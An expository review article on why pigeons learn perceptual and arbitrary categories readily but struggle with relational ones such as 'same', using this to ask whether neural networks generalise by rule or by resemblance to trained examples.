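# "Same" and "symmetrical": pigeons' difficulty with relational categories as a test of how neural networks generalise

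## Three kinds of category and the puzzle pigeons pose

To categorise is to treat different things as alike for some purpose, as when a child calls both a spaniel and a poodle "dog". Psychologists have studied how pigeons do this since 1964, when Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained birds to peck a key if a photograph contained a person and not to peck if it did not. Pigeons suit this research because they see well, will look at hundreds of pictures a week for small amounts of grain, and have no words for the things they sort, so their successes cannot depend on language. Researchers who build artificial neural networks, which also learn to sort pictures from examples, have since borrowed several of the tasks used with pigeons.

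Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) write in *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule* that pigeons quickly learn to recognise pictures of people, bodies of water, trees, letters of the alphabet and even silhouettes of oak leaves. But pigeons learn "only with difficulty, if at all" a general rule for signalling whether two arbitrary stimuli are identical, or for picking the one in a set that matches a target. Herrnstein had already written about such matters in "Riddles of Natural Categorization" (1985), and in 1989 he and his colleagues still considered the puzzle well known and unsolved.

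Pigeons' difficulty with relational categories is puzzling because these categories seem simpler than categories such as trees. Trees vary greatly in size, colour, distance and outline, and nobody can write down what all photographs of them have in common, whereas "identical" can be defined in one line. Some psychologists, including Nicholas Mackintosh, concluded that pigeons cannot master abstract relations, and researchers who shared this view attributed the weak positive results to flaws in the experiments.

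### One set of pictures, three ways to sort it

In the 1980s, Edward Wasserman's group at the University of Iowa trained pigeons on sets of photographs along the lines of ten each of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) review the results in *Concept Learning in Animals*.

The bird may have to peck one key for cats, another for flowers, and so on. Each of these groups is a *perceptual category*, one whose members look alike. The experimenter can instead divide the same forty photographs at random into four groups, each a mix of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, and assign a key to each group. Each group is then an *arbitrary category*, whose members share nothing but the response that earns food, so the bird has to memorise them. Zentall and colleagues call such classes "associative" and include among them a chair together with the spoken and written words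 for it. After about forty days of training, Wasserman's pigeons were right 79% of the time when they sorted by kind and 44% of the time when they sorted into random groups. Guessing would have given 25%, so the second group of pigeons had learned something, though slowly.

Suppose an experimenter now shows the photographs two at a time, and the pigeon must peck one key if they are identical and another if they differ, even if both show cats. "Same" is a *relational category*, which depends on how items or parts relate to one another, whatever the items are. A single photograph cannot belong to it, and the picture of the red car appears in both "same" and "different" pairs. Zentall and colleagues describe relational classes as ones that require the learner to compare stimuli. "Larger than" and "symmetrical" are also relational, though in "symmetrical" the relation holds between the two halves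 of one pattern.

Forty photographs make 40 "same" pairs and 1,560 "different" pairs, counting each left-right order separately. A bird with a good memory could in principle memorise the answers to all 1,600 and score the same on those pairs as a bird that had grasped the relation.

### Description and predication

Herrnstein and his co-workers explained the puzzle by distinguishing the pooling of evidence from *predication*. To recognise a tree, the pigeon needs a set of descriptors, which are tests for local properties such as a patch of leafy texture or a rough vertical edge, and it pools the evidence for "tree-ness" from each. They argued that such pooling is not enough for a general matching rule, however numerous and intricate the descriptors. The learner also needs predication, the ability to register a relation between the stimuli, such as "equal to" or "above", that can be stated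 without mentioning any feature of either one alone.

A learner that pools gives each picture one score for appearing on the left and another for appearing on the right, and answers "same" when a pair's two scores add up to more than some threshold *T*. This fails even with only two pictures, a cat and a car. The pairs cat–cat and car–car must both score above *T*, so the four scores involved must total more than 2*T*. The pairs cat–car and car–cat must both score below *T*, but they use the same four scores, which would then have to total less than 2*T*. No set of scores can meet both requirements, however finely the learner describes each picture.

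The learner can get round this by treating each pair as one large picture and storing an answer for it. It then has an arbitrary category whose members are pairs, and it can judge two unfamiliar pictures only by their resemblance to the old ones. Psychologists call a training example an *exemplar*, and responding to a new case according to its resemblance to trained exemplars is *exemplar-based generalisation*. A *relational rule*, by contrast, applies to any items. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which relational generalisation depends on the roles that objects fill and not on the objects' features. "Larger than" has to be the same element of thought when it links a lion to a monkey as when it links $2,000 to $1,000, so it extends to things the reasoner has never met.

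Herrnstein and his co-workers concluded that control by an abstract relation is a matter of degree. After special training, their pigeons could tell a dot inside a closed curve from a dot outside it, and they carried this over to some new curves but not others. The researchers also concluded that a natural system often "generalizes conservatively", meaning that an animal stops applying a rule when new stimuli differ too much from the trained ones. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions a pigeon "or any other system" uses a relation than whether it can, since four birds that had failed for 49 sessions later succeeded with better teaching.

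### Testing a pigeon

The standard method is conditioning with food. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, kept their birds at about 80% of their free-feeding weight so that they would work for grain. Each bird stood in a small chamber with a screen, a key to peck and a feeder. In a daily *session* it saw 80 slides for about half a minute each, and roughly half of them contained an example of the category being taught, such as a tree. During these *positive* slides, pecking brought grain at unpredictable moments, every thirty seconds on average. This delivery of food for a response is called *reinforcement*. During *negative* slides, pecking brought no grain and kept the slide on the screen for longer.

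A bird that has learned the category pecks fast at positive slides and slowly at negative ones. Herrnstein and Loveland's group counted only the pecks that came before the first grain on any slide, because the arrival of food shows that the slide is positive. They estimated the probability that a positive slide drew faster pecking than a negative one. This index is 1.0 for perfect discrimination and 0.5, the *chance level*, for a bird that cannot tell the slides apart. On slides the birds had never seen, the index averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and one particular woman, about as good as in ordinary training sessions.

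Other experimenters give the bird a choice of keys. In Wasserman's procedure, the pigeon pecked the picture thirty times, then four keys lit up around the screen and the bird "named" what it saw with a single peck, so chance was 25%. A *same-different task*, where the learner reports whether the items shown are identical, usually has two responses, so chance is 50%. In *matching-to-sample*, the learner sees a sample and picks the option that matches it.

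To find out what a bird has learned, experimenters use a *transfer test*, which presents new stimuli after training. *Full transfer* means the bird is as accurate on the new stimuli as on the trained ones, and *partial transfer* means its accuracy falls between chance and that level. After learning ten pictures of each kind, Wasserman's birds scored 81% on those pictures and 64% on new cats, flowers, cars and chairs, which is partial transfer. A drop like this is unremarkable for a perceptual category, because its members are grouped by resemblance and some new cats look more like the trained cats than others do. The same drop is much harder to interpret for a relational category. The bird may be using resemblance alone, or using the relation some of the time. It may also just be put off by the new stimuli, since pigeons are notoriously averse to novelty.

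### Training and testing a network

In 1976 Herrnstein and his co-authors doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. In 1989 Herrnstein's group suggested that the pigeon, which has to be taught a relation much as a computer has to be programmed with one, might be convenient for studying how to build a machine that sees. Machines now identify acorns and cats easily, but they learned to do so from examples, as the pigeons did, and not by being instructed in the sense Herrnstein meant.

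A *neural network* is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, into an output, such as the label "cat". The calculation contains thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with many examples. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach the answer.

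Three neural network designs are common in vision research. A *convolutional network* slides many small filters across the image. Each filter is a set of weights that responds to one local pattern wherever it appears. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so edges can combine into textures and textures into parts of objects.

A *transformer* for images cuts the picture into square patches, often sixteen pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called self-attention then revises each patch's list using all the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another directly.

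*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a *vision-language model* as a visual encoder joined to a large language model through a component that lets the language model use the encoder's output. A user can show the model a picture, ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer in words.

To find out whether training has worked, engineers set some of the examples aside at random beforehand and measure accuracy on them afterwards. This is a *held-out test*. The pictures are new to the network, but they come from the same source as the training pictures and share all their regularities, including accidental ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case to show what can slip through. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the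 moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images, which had the same layout. When the experimenters removed the link between position and shape, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network had sorted by position and ignored shape. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular way out, because its filters work alike at every position.)

At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, on position, or on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. No held-out test could have told these rules apart, but an *out-of-distribution* test can, because its stimuli are of a different kind from the training set and not merely unseen. Choosing the simplest rule that fits does not guarantee the right one either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a training set of all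 strings of zeros and ones up to four characters long, in which only 01 and 0011 count as positive. Both the rule "some zeros, then equally many ones" and a list of the two strings fit this set. The list may well be shorter to write down, but it fails on 000111.

Experimenters can misread animals' behaviour in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

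Today's image networks are far larger than the star-and-moon network, but they still rely on an object's background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from typical to very unsuitable and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models. Every model's accuracy declined steadily as the mismatch grew, falling by 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-fitting backgrounds to the worst. When six representative models were given the background with the object removed, they still named the missing object 13% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand labels. Still, accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 points when objects appeared on a plain background, so most of the evidence the models use does come from the object.

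A learner that relies on context to recognise a cow may still know a good deal about cows. The difficulty is more basic with "same" and "symmetrical", because a learner can answer from the relation itself or from resemblance to past examples, and on most test items both give the same answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests current vision-language models on items where the two give different answers, so that a model must choose between them. The question, which first arose with pigeons, is whether a network that scores well on new cases of a relation is applying the relation or responding to how much those cases resemble its training examples.

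## Perceptual and arbitrary categories, which pigeons learn readily

In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs with people in them, and the birds then correctly sorted photographs they had never seen. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, treat such transfer as the hallmark of category learning, because a bird that had only memorised the training pictures could not sort new ones. Herrnstein and Loveland wrote that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one.

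Photographs of people may differ from other photographs in their settings, so a bird could be sorting them by setting. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, describe an experiment by Edwards and Honig that avoided this problem by using the same scenes with and without people. Pigeons learned quickly when pecking at the scenes with people earned food. When pecking at the empty scenes earned food instead, other pigeons learned as slowly as birds that had to memorise a random assignment. Both groups saw the same pictures divided in the same way, so the difference must come from which pictures earned food. A response can become attached to a person in the picture, but not to a person's absence.

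Pigeons have since learned to tell apart human faces, emotional expressions and the paintings of different artists. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, trained pigeons to sort microscope images of human breast tissue into benign and malignant. Each bird trained on sets of 24 images, half of them malignant, and pecked a blue or a yellow button to classify each one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in fifteen days. The experimenters then mixed in 24 new images and rewarded either answer to these with food, so that the test could not teach the birds the right answers. The pigeons were right on 87% of the familiar images and 85% of the new ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so their learning transferred fully.

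Malignant samples tended to be darker, so the birds might have been relying on that alone. Levenson and colleagues therefore trained four other pigeons on images in a single purplish hue, with brightness and contrast evened out by hand. These birds learned the training images well but did noticeably worse on new ones, though still better than chance. Colour and brightness had evidently helped the earlier birds generalise, but pigeons could also generalise, less well, from shape and texture. Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) later extended the method to video in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*. All of their pigeons learned to sort ultrasound videos of the heart into two categories, although the fastest bird needed 42 daily sessions.

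### Memorising pictures that have nothing in common

Levenson and colleagues also trained four pigeons to judge whether a mass on a breast X-ray was benign or malignant, which trained radiologists find difficult as well. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%, one of which never did reliably better than chance. On the first day of testing, the four averaged 71% on familiar images and 50% on new ones. They had learned the images one at a time, which did not help them classify new ones. For the birds, "malignant mass" was an arbitrary category, even though a pathologist could give the medical reason for every label.

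Levenson and colleagues estimated that pigeons can recall more than 1,800 pictures. Such estimates depend on how the experimenter allows for guessing. A bird that chooses between two keys and is right on 75% of the pictures may know only half of them, because it will get half of the rest right by luck.

Resemblance can even interfere with memorising. Pusch and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons saw geometric objects from different angles. The birds immediately grouped views of the same shape, but they never learned a random grouping that mixed views of different shapes.

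In another of Wasserman's experiments, pigeons relied first on resemblance and later on memory. His group assigned two keys to pictures of one kind and two other keys to pictures of a second kind. A bird that knew only the kinds could narrow the choice to two keys and be right half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing among all four. To do better, it had to learn the key for each picture. Soto and Wasserman report that the pigeons first learned which two keys went with each kind and only later learned the key for each picture.

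A pigeon that has memorised an arbitrary category may have learned only which key goes with each picture, or it may also have come to treat the pictures as belonging together. To find out, experimenters teach the bird something new about some members of the category and then test it on the others. When pigeons had given the same response to two kinds of object that look nothing alike, new learning about one kind carried over to the other without further training. Soto and Wasserman cite a 1988 study by William Vaughan for the same effect in sets of dissimilar pictures grouped at random. This effect, which psychologists call *stimulus equivalence*, goes beyond memorising a list, but it only links pictures that the bird has already seen in training. A new photograph does not belong to a random set until the experimenter assigns it to one, so pigeons cannot pass the usual transfer test, which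 uses new pictures, on an arbitrary category.

### Learning from errors

The leading explanation of all these results is *associative learning*, in which an animal gradually strengthens or weakens links between what it perceives and what it does. Most modern versions use a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

change in strength = learning rate × (reward − summed strength)

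The *strength* of a feature measures how far it pushes the animal towards a response. The summed strength of all the features present is a prediction of the reward. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error, the difference between the actual and predicted reward, the animal corrects on each trial. The animal learns quickly when the outcome is a surprise and stops learning when the prediction is right.

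Suppose a pigeon earns food for pecking at photographs of cats. The photographs all share one feature, pointed ears, and each has its own background. The learning rate is 0.2, food counts as 1 and no food as 0, and every associative strength starts at 0.

On the first trial, the bird sees a cat on a sofa, pecks, and gets food. The summed strength was 0, so the error is 1, and ears and sofa each gain 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

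On the second trial, the bird sees a cat on a lawn. The ears have a strength of 0.2 and the lawn has none, so the prediction is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. The ears and the lawn each gain 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The ears now have a strength of 0.36 and the lawn 0.16, while the sofa, which was absent, remains at 0.2.

The bird is now shown a new picture, of a cat on the bonnet of a car. The ears already have a strength of 0.36, so the bird has some tendency to peck. A picture of a bridge, which shares nothing with the two earlier cat pictures, has a strength of 0. The response has spread to new cats because they share a feature with the old ones, and the bird has needed no definition of a cat. If the experimenter next shows an empty sofa and gives no food, the error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the sofa's strength drops by 0.04 to 0.16. Over many trials, misleading backgrounds lose their strength while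 the ears keep theirs.

Fabian Soto and Wasserman built a model of pigeon categorisation on this principle. In their *common-elements model*, each picture activates a set of elements, some shared by many members of a category and others specific to that picture. Wasserman, Turner and Güntürkün (2024), in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*, describe recordings from pigeon brains that are consistent with this model. In one visual area of the forebrain, the combined activity of just 33 nerve cells was enough to identify the category "human", although no single cell's activity was.

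The model explains why arbitrary categories take longer to learn. If the left key is correct for half the cats and the right key for the other half, pecking either key is rewarded about equally often when ears are present, so ears cannot help the bird choose. The bird must rely on elements unique to each picture, which gain strength only when that picture appears. Training with more pictures per category should shift strength towards the features the pictures share, because each background appears less often. Consistent with this, Soto and Wasserman report that pigeons trained with more pictures learn a perceptual category more slowly but do better on new examples. Pigeons can still learn when no training picture is repeated, though even more slowly.

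### A category that no simple rule captures

Sorting photographs of cats may reveal little about how pigeons learn, since nobody can list the elements a pigeon sees in a photograph. Wasserman's group therefore used round patches of black and white stripes that varied only in the width and tilt of the stripes. Each patch can be plotted as a point on a graph with stripe width on one axis and tilt on the other, and a category is a region of that graph.

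Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, drew two rings on the map, one inside the other, and cut each into four sections. They divided the eight sections between two categories so that the categories could not be separated by width alone, by tilt alone, or by a rule such as "inner ring against outer ring". Four pigeons saw newly generated patches and pecked one of two buttons, with food for a correct answer. After a wrong answer, the bird saw the same patch again until it chose correctly, and these repeats did not count towards the score.

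The pigeons' accuracy began at about 50% and ended at an average of 68%. Wasserman, Turner and Güntürkün add that it was 73% in the middle of the sections and 63% near their borders. These scores are modest and come from only four birds, but the birds could not have achieved them by remembering individual patches, because the patches did not repeat. They must have learned roughly which regions of the map went with which button. The drop near the borders would be expected if learning about each patch carried over to neighbouring patches, including those in the other category.

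Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, turned this idea into a model and fitted it to the birds. The model places 400 points on the map, each with a strength for each category. When a patch appears, it activates every point according to how close that point lies to the patch, and the strengths of the activated points decide the response. After the feedback, each point changes as follows:

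change in strength = learning rate × (feedback − the point's own strength) × closeness

Feedback is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other, and closeness falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. A point with a closeness of 0.5 therefore moves half as far as one right under the patch. Unlike the rule in the cat example, this rule adjusts each point using that point's own error, not the error of the summed prediction. The model has only two adjustable numbers, the learning rate and how quickly closeness falls, and Turner and Wasserman estimated both separately for each bird.

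With these two numbers, the model closely followed the learning curves of 24 pigeons on four different tasks. It also reproduced a result from an earlier task in which the inner ring formed one category and the whole outer ring the other. The pigeons learned this task to better than 85% accuracy. They were then more accurate on new patches inside the inner ring and beyond the outer ring than on the patches they had trained on, an effect called *peak shift*. The trained rings are next to each other, so some of the wrong response generalises from each ring to its neighbour. Less of it reaches the untrained regions, which are further from the opposite category.

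A good fit shows that such a mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, but pigeons may have others too. Turner and Wasserman acknowledge that they tried only one kind of associative model and that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies under other conditions.

In the University of Iowa's article *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech* (2023), Wasserman said that AI uses "the same system or an equivalent system" as the pigeon. He complained that people admire AI yet dismiss associative learning in animals as rigid and unsophisticated. The comparison is fair as far as the learning rule goes, because the usual method of training a neural network with a single layer of weights is almost exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But Turner and Wasserman's model is given a map of width and tilt, whereas a modern image network starts with the brightness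 of thousands of dots and has to learn, through many layers, which properties of the picture to measure. The shared rule therefore explains how both learners use their errors, but much less about what they end up measuring.

### Whether pigeons use simple rules at all

The map of stripes also allows a direct test of rule use. In a *rule-based* task, the border between two categories runs parallel to one side of the map, so a learner can follow the rule "thick stripes left, thin stripes right" and ignore tilt. In an *information-integration* task, the experimenter rotates the arrangement by 45 degrees, which makes the border diagonal. The learner then needs both width and tilt, and no short verbal rule works. A learner that only links regions of the map to responses should find the two tasks equally hard.

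People and macaques learn the rule-based task much faster than the other task, but pigeons do not. The review *Categorization: The View from Animal Cognition* (2016) describes an experiment by J. David Smith and his co-workers, with eight pigeons on each task, in which neither learning speed nor final accuracy differed between the tasks.

O'Donoghue, Broschard and Wasserman (2020), in *Pigeons exhibit flexibility but not rule formation in dimensional learning*, changed the task once a pigeon had reached 85% accuracy, so that the other property of the patches decided the answer. Some patches kept their old answer, some now had the opposite answer, and some came from a part of the map that the bird had never seen. A bird that discovered the new rule should have improved on all of them together. Turner and Wasserman separated the three groups and found that accuracy began high on the patches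 that had kept their answer, near chance on the unfamiliar ones, and well below chance on the reversed ones, where it rose slowly. The pattern was the same whether or not a simple rule was available.

*Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2019) at first seems to point the other way. Qadri, Ashby and colleagues trained pigeons on patches from one part of the map and tested them on another part, where the same border continued. A person who has learned a rule about tilt applies it there almost perfectly. Seven of the eight pigeons completed the training, again with no difference in speed between the tasks. The three birds trained on the rule-based task all scored above chance on the new patches, two at 63.9% and one at 80.6%. Of the four trained on the diagonal border, three scored between 41.7% and 47.2%, no different from guessing, and the fourth scored 31.9%, reliably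 worse than guessing.

Taken alone, this suggests that the birds used a rule in one task but not in the other, but a further test supported rule use in only one of the three rule-trained birds. Qadri and colleagues tested the same birds on ten small clusters of patches scattered across the map. A bird that applies a rule should do best on patches far from the border, since they are the clearest cases. One bird did, but the other two did better close to the border, nearer to what they had been trained on.

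Qadri and colleagues compared mathematical models of each bird's choices and favoured one in which the pigeon learns separate strengths for width and for tilt and adds them up. A bird that has learned to peck red for steep stripes will then peck red for steep stripes of an unfamiliar width, because the strength it learned for that tilt still applies. This looks like following a rule but is ordinary generalisation along one scale. The model can also explain why one bird scored below chance. The new patches lay further along both scales, so a new "red" patch could match the old "green" patches on one scale and lie beyond all the trained patches on the other. Equal speed of learning on the two tasks is consistent with this account. When the researchers trained 10,000 simulated networks of this type on each task, the networks needed on average 60.6 sessions for the rule-based task and 61.5 for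 the diagonal one, a gap too small to detect with a handful of birds.

The evidence against rules is stronger than the evidence for any particular model. A version of the map model fitted the three rule-trained birds best, provided that learning spread two to eight times as far along one scale as along the other. But the real birds learned the two tasks at equal speeds, and simulations with such an uneven spread did not. It therefore remains unclear whether pigeons register width and tilt separately or as a single combination.

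An older test uses simple objects instead of stripes. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins took eight objects that differed in three either-or properties, such as black or white, triangle or square, and large or small. There are six basic ways of dividing the eight into two groups of four. In Type 1, a single property decides the group, so all the black objects might go in one and all the white ones in the other. In Type 6, no regularity helps, and the learner has to memorise every object. Type 2 combines two properties in an *exclusive-or*. For example, black triangles and white squares might form one group, and white triangles and black squares the other. Neither colour nor shape helps on its own, but a person can put the answer into words, and people do far better on Type 2 than its complexity would suggest. Psychologists have long treated this as the hallmark of rule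 use.

In *Pigeon Category Learning*, Navarro, Jani and Wasserman (2019) trained pigeons on all six types at the same time. The birds were generally weak on Type 2, and the researchers found no sign that they used rules. They group pigeons with monkeys as animals that solve these tasks using only the physical properties of the training objects. The difficulty matters beyond the six types because Type 2 has the same form as the cat-and-car pairs on which pooling fails.

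## Why learning from examples need not yield a rule for "same"

The contradiction that the pooling learner faced on the cat-and-car pairs arises with any two pictures, A and B. Together, the pairs AA and BB use the same four strengths as AB and BA, so a learner that only adds strengths cannot score both AA and BB above both AB and BA, however long it trains.

An adding learner can still beat chance. Suppose it numbers the pictures and answers "same" unless the left picture has the lower number. It can do this by addition alone if each picture's strength is its number on the left and minus that number on the right. It then gets every "same" pair and half the "different" pairs correct, or 75% overall if the two kinds of trial are equally common. No adding learner can do better, however many pictures there are, because any two pictures A and B make four pairs, AA, BB, AB and BA, and it must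 get at least one of them wrong. The error-correction rule would not produce even this solution. "Same" is correct half the time for any given picture on either side, so all the strengths drift to about the same level and the learner guesses. A bird that scores 90% on its training pairs must therefore be doing more than adding up what it has learned about single pictures.

A pigeon that learns to tell "same" pairs from "different" ones might be memorising whole pairs, which would help it only with pairs it has already seen. If a bird has memorised all 64 pairs of eight pictures and the experimenter adds a ninth picture, there are 17 new pairs that the bird has no memory of. The psychologist Gary Marcus opens *Relations between Variables* (2003) with a similar point made in 1962 by Frank Rosenblatt, who worked on an early neural network called the perceptron. Rosenblatt wrote that a simple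 perceptron could acquire a relation such as "A above B" only by "a sort of exhaustive rote-learning procedure", in which someone teaches it every case.

### Transfer by resemblance alone

A learner that stores pairs need not be silent on new ones if it also responds to resemblance. Exemplar models work this way. In the version that follows, each stored pair supports its own answer according to how closely the new pair matches it, and the match is the resemblance on the left multiplied by the resemblance on the right. Multiplying means that a stored pair counts for much only if both of its pictures match. (Adding the two resemblances would bring the contradiction back.)

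Suppose the learner has stored AA and BB as "same" and AB and BA as "different", with equal numbers of trials for each. Resemblance runs from 0 for pictures with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. With values invented for illustration, a new picture, C, resembles both A and B by 0.1. The pair CC then matches each stored pair by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the evidence for the two answers is equal and the learner guesses.

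Now let C resemble A by 0.8 and B by 0.1. The average evidence is

"same": (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.325

"different": (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.08

A learner that responds in proportion to the evidence will answer "same" on 80% of such trials. It does this without having seen C before or comparing the left picture with the right one, because CC looks a good deal like AA. The evidence for "same" minus the evidence for "different" equals half the square of the difference between C's resemblances to the two training pictures. This is never negative, so on a new identical pair, resemblance either favours the correct answer or leaves the learner guessing.

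The model fails on some new "different" pairs. If D resembles B by 0.8 and A by 0.1, the figures for the pair CD are the reverse of those for CC, and the learner correctly answers "different". But if another new picture, E, resembles A as closely as C does, the pair CE gets exactly the same evidence as CC, and the learner answers "same" even if C and E obviously differ. Such errors are evidence of exemplar-based generalisation, provided the experimenter has checked that the learner can tell C from E.

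A larger training set makes above-chance transfer more likely. Suppose each trained picture has a 5% chance of closely resembling any given new one. The chance that a new picture has at least one close match is about 34% with 8 trained pictures and about 96% with 64. One close match counts for less among many stored pairs, but it can still favour the right answer. If C resembles one of the 64 pictures by 0.8 and the rest by 0.1, the average resemblance of the pair CC to the stored pairs is 0.020 for "same" and 0.012 for "different". Better transfer after training on more pictures, which experimenters have looked for in pigeons, is therefore to be expected with a relational rule, but resemblance alone would also produce it.

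Neuroscientists who study memory face the same ambiguity. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, describe models in which the brain stores each experience separately and generalises only when a new case prompts it to retrieve several of them. They warn that a correct response to something new does not by itself show that the animal has formed a general representation. A better test uses new items that are equally unlike every trained item, as in the first calculation, where the exemplar model can only guess.

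### Marcus's argument

In the 1990s, Marcus used such a test on infants and on neural networks. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and attended longer to those that broke the familiar pattern. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, recount that a further experiment compared ABB with AAB, because both contain an immediate repetition and infants could not tell them apart by listening for one. The researchers also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next. It did well on the training syllables but poorly on the new ones.

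Marcus's clearest illustration is a copying task. The learner sees that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then say what goes with 1111. People answer 1111, but a network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, trained only on numbers that end in 0, generally gives 1110.

The cause lies in the training procedure. When a network corrects an error, the change to the weight on a connection from an input unit is

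change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the input unit

If the last digit is 0 in every training example, the last input unit is never active, so the product is always 0 and the weights leading out of that unit never change. For the same reason, the absent sofa kept its strength when the pigeon saw the cat on the lawn. The output side has a similar limit, since the weights into each output unit change only according to that unit's error. Learning to copy the first three digits therefore doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. Marcus calls this *training independence*.

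He also found that earlier training on the fourth digit was not enough for a network to generalise copying to it. He trained a network to invert all sixteen numbers, turning every 1 into 0 and every 0 into 1, and then taught it to copy only the numbers that ended in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111, although its last input unit had been active many times during the inversion training. Similarly, a network trained on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" could not complete "a blicket is a", even after training on other sentences containing "blicket".

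*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) turns this reasoning into a theorem about symmetry. If swapping two things changes neither a learning procedure nor its training data, it cannot change what the procedure learns. Suppose each item has its own input unit in each position, and neither Y nor Z appears in training. Swapping Y and Z in the right-hand position only leaves the training data unchanged but turns the pair YY into YZ. The learner must therefore respond to YY and YZ alike, although one is "same" and the other "different". Adding layers to the network does not help. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms, including deep networks, but only for some ways of encoding the items.

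Marcus limited his claim in two ways that later summaries often omit. First, he did not consider the output 1110 a mistake, because the last digit had never been 1 in training and the output was a sound inference from those examples. Training independence is a fault only in a model of an organism that generalises freely, and he allowed that such networks might suit tasks in which organisms do not. Second, he exempted networks that represent a whole variable with a single unit. If one input unit can take any value and connects to one output unit with a weight of 1, the network copies every number, including those absent from training. Marcus regarded such a network as a way of implementing an algebraic rule in neurons, and so not as an alternative to rules.

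Alhama and Zuidema report that Michiro Negishi trained a recurrent network on syllables described by two continuous quantities, the height of the vowel and the place in the mouth where the consonant is formed. The network's predictions were worse for sentences that broke the pattern, much as infants had shown more interest in such sentences. Marcus answered that a unit that can take any value already acts as a variable. Alhama and Zuidema doubt this, because later layers distort the signal and no exact copy of it is available.

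### The reply from Geiger and colleagues

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accept the mathematics of Marcus's argument and support it with their own proof. They reject the premise that a new item must reach the network through units that were inactive in training. That premise holds for what they call *featural* codes. One such code gives each item its own unit, so that A is 100, B is 010 and a new item C is 001, and the third unit stays at 0 until C appears. Another has one unit for "red" and another for "circle", which lets the network handle a red circle after training on red squares and blue circles, but not if it saw no circles in training.

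Modern networks mostly use another kind of code, in which each item is a list of numbers and no single number has a meaning of its own. A might be (0.3, −0.7) and C might be (0.9, 0.1). The two units that carry these numbers have been active throughout training, so the weights that C uses have already been adjusted.

In the simplest experiment, Geiger and colleagues gave a network two items side by side, each a list of ten random numbers, and trained it to answer "same" or "different". The network had one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 100 units. Half the training pairs were identical, and the network saw no pair twice. When tested on items that were not in any training pair, it scored above chance almost at once and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Networks learned "same" faster when the researchers had first adjusted the lists by training on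 other tasks, such as sorting the items by up to ten either-or properties.

The researchers also wrote out weights that let such a network solve the task. For each number in the code, one hidden unit computes left minus right, another computes right minus left, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output adds up all the results, and the network answers "same" if the total falls below some threshold. Identical items give 0, while A and C above give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The proof that an adding learner cannot solve the task does not apply to this network because it replaces negatives with 0. Without that step, the two differences would cancel and every pair would give 0.

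This solution is never quite perfect, because the network's output varies smoothly with its input. If the network classifies an item paired with itself as "same", it must also classify that item paired with a sufficiently similar one as "same". Training can make this margin as narrow as one likes but cannot remove it. The network has learned to test whether two items are closer than some threshold, which is equivalent to testing whether they are the same only when different items are well apart.

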